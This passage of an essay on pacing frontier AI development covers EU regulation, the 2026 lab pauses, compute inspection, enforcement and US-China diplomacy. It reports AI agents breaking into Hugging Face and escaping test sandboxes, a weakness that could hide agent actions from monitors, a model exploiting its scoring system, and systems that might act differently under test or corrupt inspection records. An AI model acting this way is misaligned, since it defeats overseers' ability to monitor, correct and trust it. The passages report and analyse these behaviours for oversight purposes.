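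Companies can also disagree about whether to slow down. While OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if people followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, because they were judging different models with different protections. But a common speed limit would need a judge independent of both companies.

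The European Union has gone furthest towards creating a regulator that could enforce such limits. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

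These powers are better suited to limiting what companies sell than how fast they improve their models. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but that is when a company would use a new model to build the next one. The compute threshold doesn't limit the rate of improvement either. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, after three years a training run just below the threshold achieves what would have taken 27 times as much computing three years earlier.

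A speed limit in American law seems unlikely soon. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

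### The pauses of July to September 2026

The summer's pauses are the best evidence of how quickly developers can respond, although none of them was a response to the speed of progress.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test | Some uses of advanced models in research; reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning after two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
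| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra might have Critical hacking ability | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Each job once it met the rules |
| Anthropic, July to August | Its models entered real computer systems during outside tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | The tests and most training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both on 1 October, after 11 days |

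OpenAI was slow to recognise the July break-in. It says in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents then overloaded a software service they were using to communicate, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. The company resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert.

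OpenAI now aims to respond much faster. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it tries to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the 27 June test, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, would stop unless somebody could show that it was safe.

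Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July, and reported three on 30 July. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could misbehave so badly.

The controller in the earlier throttle example could tolerate a delay of up to 8.8 months, so it could easily handle even the 23 days from alert to containment. If the limit let capability double every three weeks, however, 23 days would be about the longest delay the controller could tolerate.

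But a break-in is much easier to notice than a change in the rate of progress. A monitor can flag a single suspicious command within minutes, while a capability trend precise enough to act on may already be six months old. The companies have shown that they can act quickly, but they still have no equally fast way to measure the rate of improvement.

The pauses were also narrow. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations in August, and it moved safety work to the new secure systems first. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted the largest one. Researchers could think about better algorithms the whole time. Anthropic had tried a measure that applied to people as well as computers. In a security drive that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers and some model-training researchers to security,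 reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Short, complete halts could in principle enforce a limit on the rate of improvement. A developer whose capability grows by 12 per cent a month when work continues could meet a limit of 10 per cent by stopping for about five days each month, much as a thermostat switches a boiler on and off. This would work only if the halts stopped all progress. If researchers saved up ideas during each halt and used them when work resumed, the average rate would hardly change.

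### Can outsiders check?

Computing is easier to inspect than research. A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a town. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could later collect the snapshots, and the developer would have to prove from its records how it had trained those models. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret stock.

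Sampling makes this practical. Suppose a registered site has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that run at 40 per cent of their top speed. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A company that tried to hide the same run on 1,000 of the chips would need eight years to finish it. An inspector who took snapshots from 50 random chips every month would have a 39 per cent chance of catching the run in any given month, and a more than 99 per cent chance within a year.

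Better algorithms would make the inspections less effective. If training became three times as efficient every year, the hidden run would take 107 days after three years, and three monthly samples would have a 78 per cent chance of catching it. After six years, the run would take only four days and would probably fall between two samples. The inspector would have to sample more often or include much smaller groups of chips, so checking would take more resources as the algorithms improved.

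Algorithms are harder to inspect. A new training method may be a few lines of code, and discovering it uses no unusual amount of power. Chan and colleagues propose measuring efficiency by the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score. Inspectors could ask for this measure, but a company that wanted to look slow could leave its best method out of the test. To find that method, inspectors would need access to internal documents, code and staff, which companies guard closely because a rival could copy their discoveries.

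Some of that access now exists. METR, as described earlier, investigated the pace of research inside Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes.

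The public had to rely on OpenAI to learn even when its September training pause had ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. A regulator enforcing a monthly limit would need to know about such a change the same day, preferably from a meter that the company couldn't adjust.

The AI systems that a limit restricts may also act against it. A capable system could behave differently when it recognises a test, or interfere with the records inspectors rely on. Ord adds that one misaligned system involved in AI research might deliberately corrupt every later system. Inspectors should therefore get at least some of their evidence from sources the systems can't reach, such as electricity meters and sealed logs.

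Companies increasingly use AI to check their systems. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and argues that safeguards will then improve along with the models. After the September incident, it sent teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's findings that the agents escaped from closed test environments, reached the internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these faults before it resumed training. Using AI for these checks helps oversight keep up with capability, but a model may miss a flaw that it shares with the system it is checking.

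The checking also takes computing away from research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, a laboratory could therefore do about 17 per cent less of that work.

### What would follow a breach?

A developer that exceeds a speed limit can correct the breach by waiting, a remedy that most safety rules lack. Suppose the limit is 0.1 × I a month and a new model is 1.5 times as capable as its predecessor. That improvement should have taken at least four months. If the model is ready after two, the company could return to the limit by holding it for another two months before using it in research or selling it. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or decide how much punishment the company deserved.

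Developers can sometimes undo progress as well. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to exploit its scoring system. It went back to an earlier saved copy and changed the training tasks. A company could similarly discard a training run that breached a speed limit, though its staff would remember what they had learned from it.

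Waiting works only if the company obeys. It could secretly use a locked-away model for research, and would be most tempted to do so when the model was much better than its predecessor. The European fine might not deter a company that expected a breach to increase its profit by more than 3 per cent of its turnover. Taking the model off the European market would cost the company more, but would not stop it from using the model to build a successor.

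American companies face even less pressure. In September, the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company may still choose to slow down, as OpenAI did in August. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The managers who would decide whether to slow down again also have to meet the next release date.

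The people with authority to stop a run must also be willing to use it. On 27 June OpenAI had a working sensor and staff on call, but the staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Officials enforcing a speed limit might also hesitate, because the true rate could be 9 per cent a month when the measured rate is 12. A rule that triggered a delay automatically would avoid this problem, but it would cause some unnecessary delays.

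### What would rivals do?

A company that pauses briefly on its own loses little ground. If its rival's capability grows by 10 per cent a month, the rival gains about 3.5 per cent during an 11-day halt. A permanent limit would put the company much further behind, because the gap would keep growing. If it kept to 5 per cent a month while its rival grew by 10, it would be behind by a factor of three after two years. This may explain why AI companies have paused alone but want coordination on the general pace of progress.

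Anthropic says that pacing within a company means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, while pacing across the field means preventing a race in which everyone cuts corners. It says governments and companies would have to arrange field-wide pacing together, in a way that others could verify. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination. The company itself wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

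Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent evaluators would first work inside the laboratories, then the companies would coordinate their pace, and eventually countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The order makes sense, since an agreement on speed would be worth little if the companies could not see one another's progress.

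Whether cheating is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly it is detected. Suppose two companies agree to limit the growth of their AI's capability to 10 per cent a month, but one secretly grows its AI's capability by 20 per cent. If inspectors find out after a month, the cheat is 9 per cent ahead. After six months it is 69 per cent ahead, and after a year its AI is 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. Six months may be enough to decide the race, so an agreement that relied on yearly reports would be fragile.

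Not every company wants an agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Opinion within Meta seems to vary. In a November essay, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might not keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. According to VOA, he wrote that researchers would have to depart meaningfully from the "default path".

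An American agreement would not cover China. In September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. One uses the term "super intelligence" and the other "AI", but both give the end of November as the deadline for the next exchange.

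Before Trump's trip to China that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents. Shared tests would be a useful start for rate control, because countries can't agree on a rate of improvement without agreeing how to measure it.

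The published results were more modest. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 19 November, Xi said the countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The agreement covers military use of AI and would not slow the development of more capable systems.

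On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department put new limits on the remote use of some advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. Export controls could slow Chinese progress, making it easier for American companies to slow down too. They could also convince China that any limit America proposed was meant to preserve an American lead. The dispute over chips was unresolved, and the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

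Arms control offers some hope, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles while they were rivals. Inspectors could count chips and data centres much as they counted missiles and silos, but they could not see most algorithmic progress. Countries would therefore have to set the limit on computing low enough to offset discoveries they could not detect, or accept that a compliant country might still improve its AI faster than they had intended.

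### Would an AI restrain itself?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans suggests that an AI might have its own reasons to avoid some kinds of self-improvement. He starts from Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. More resources mean more paperclips, so a sufficiently powerful version of this AI would take everything people own.

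Gans models this as an economy without property rights, in which anyone can take resources from anyone weaker. The AI starts with no power but can use resources to gain it. If each extra unit of power always brings in more resources than it takes to acquire, the AI keeps gaining power until it is stronger than every human and has taken everything.

He then adds two assumptions about how an AI gains power:

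- An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specific goals of their own.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

The paperclip AI now has the same problem with the specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist seeks power rather than paperclips, and will be stronger than the AI that created it. Suppose the paperclip AI has 10 units of metal and the specialist could seize another 100. The specialist would use all 110 to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI with nothing. The paperclip AI does better by keeping its 10 units and never switching the specialist on. Gans proves that, under his assumptions, no AI without power of its own would activate a power-seeking one.

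The restraint doesn't extend to research. In Gans's model, an AI that only does research cannot seize anything, so the paperclip AI can switch one on without losing control of its own resources. Improvement through research could therefore go as fast as before. Gans's result concerns which abilities an AI would develop, and gives no reason to expect slower improvement.

The proposal also depends on keeping research and power apart, and real developers may be unable to do that. OpenAI's tests of Astra found large advances in programming and hacking at the same time. A system that is good at writing code for AI research may also be good at breaking into computers, even if nobody built it for that. People in today's laboratories decide whether to train the next model, so a model's reluctance would matter only if it could influence that decision.

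Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could solve the control problem by giving its successor the right goal, such as seizing resources and handing them over. The successor could never be certain that it had finished the job, so it might keep gathering power in case it needed more, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted. An AI would have no obvious advantage over people in writing a goal that avoided this.

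He leaves open whether an AI might improve itself without creating a separate successor. If it could rewrite its own program and still commit itself to its original goal, there would be no control problem between the two versions, and the reason for restraint would disappear. An AI that learned to make its successors share its aims would be free to improve as fast as it could, even if people still didn't know how to give it human aims.
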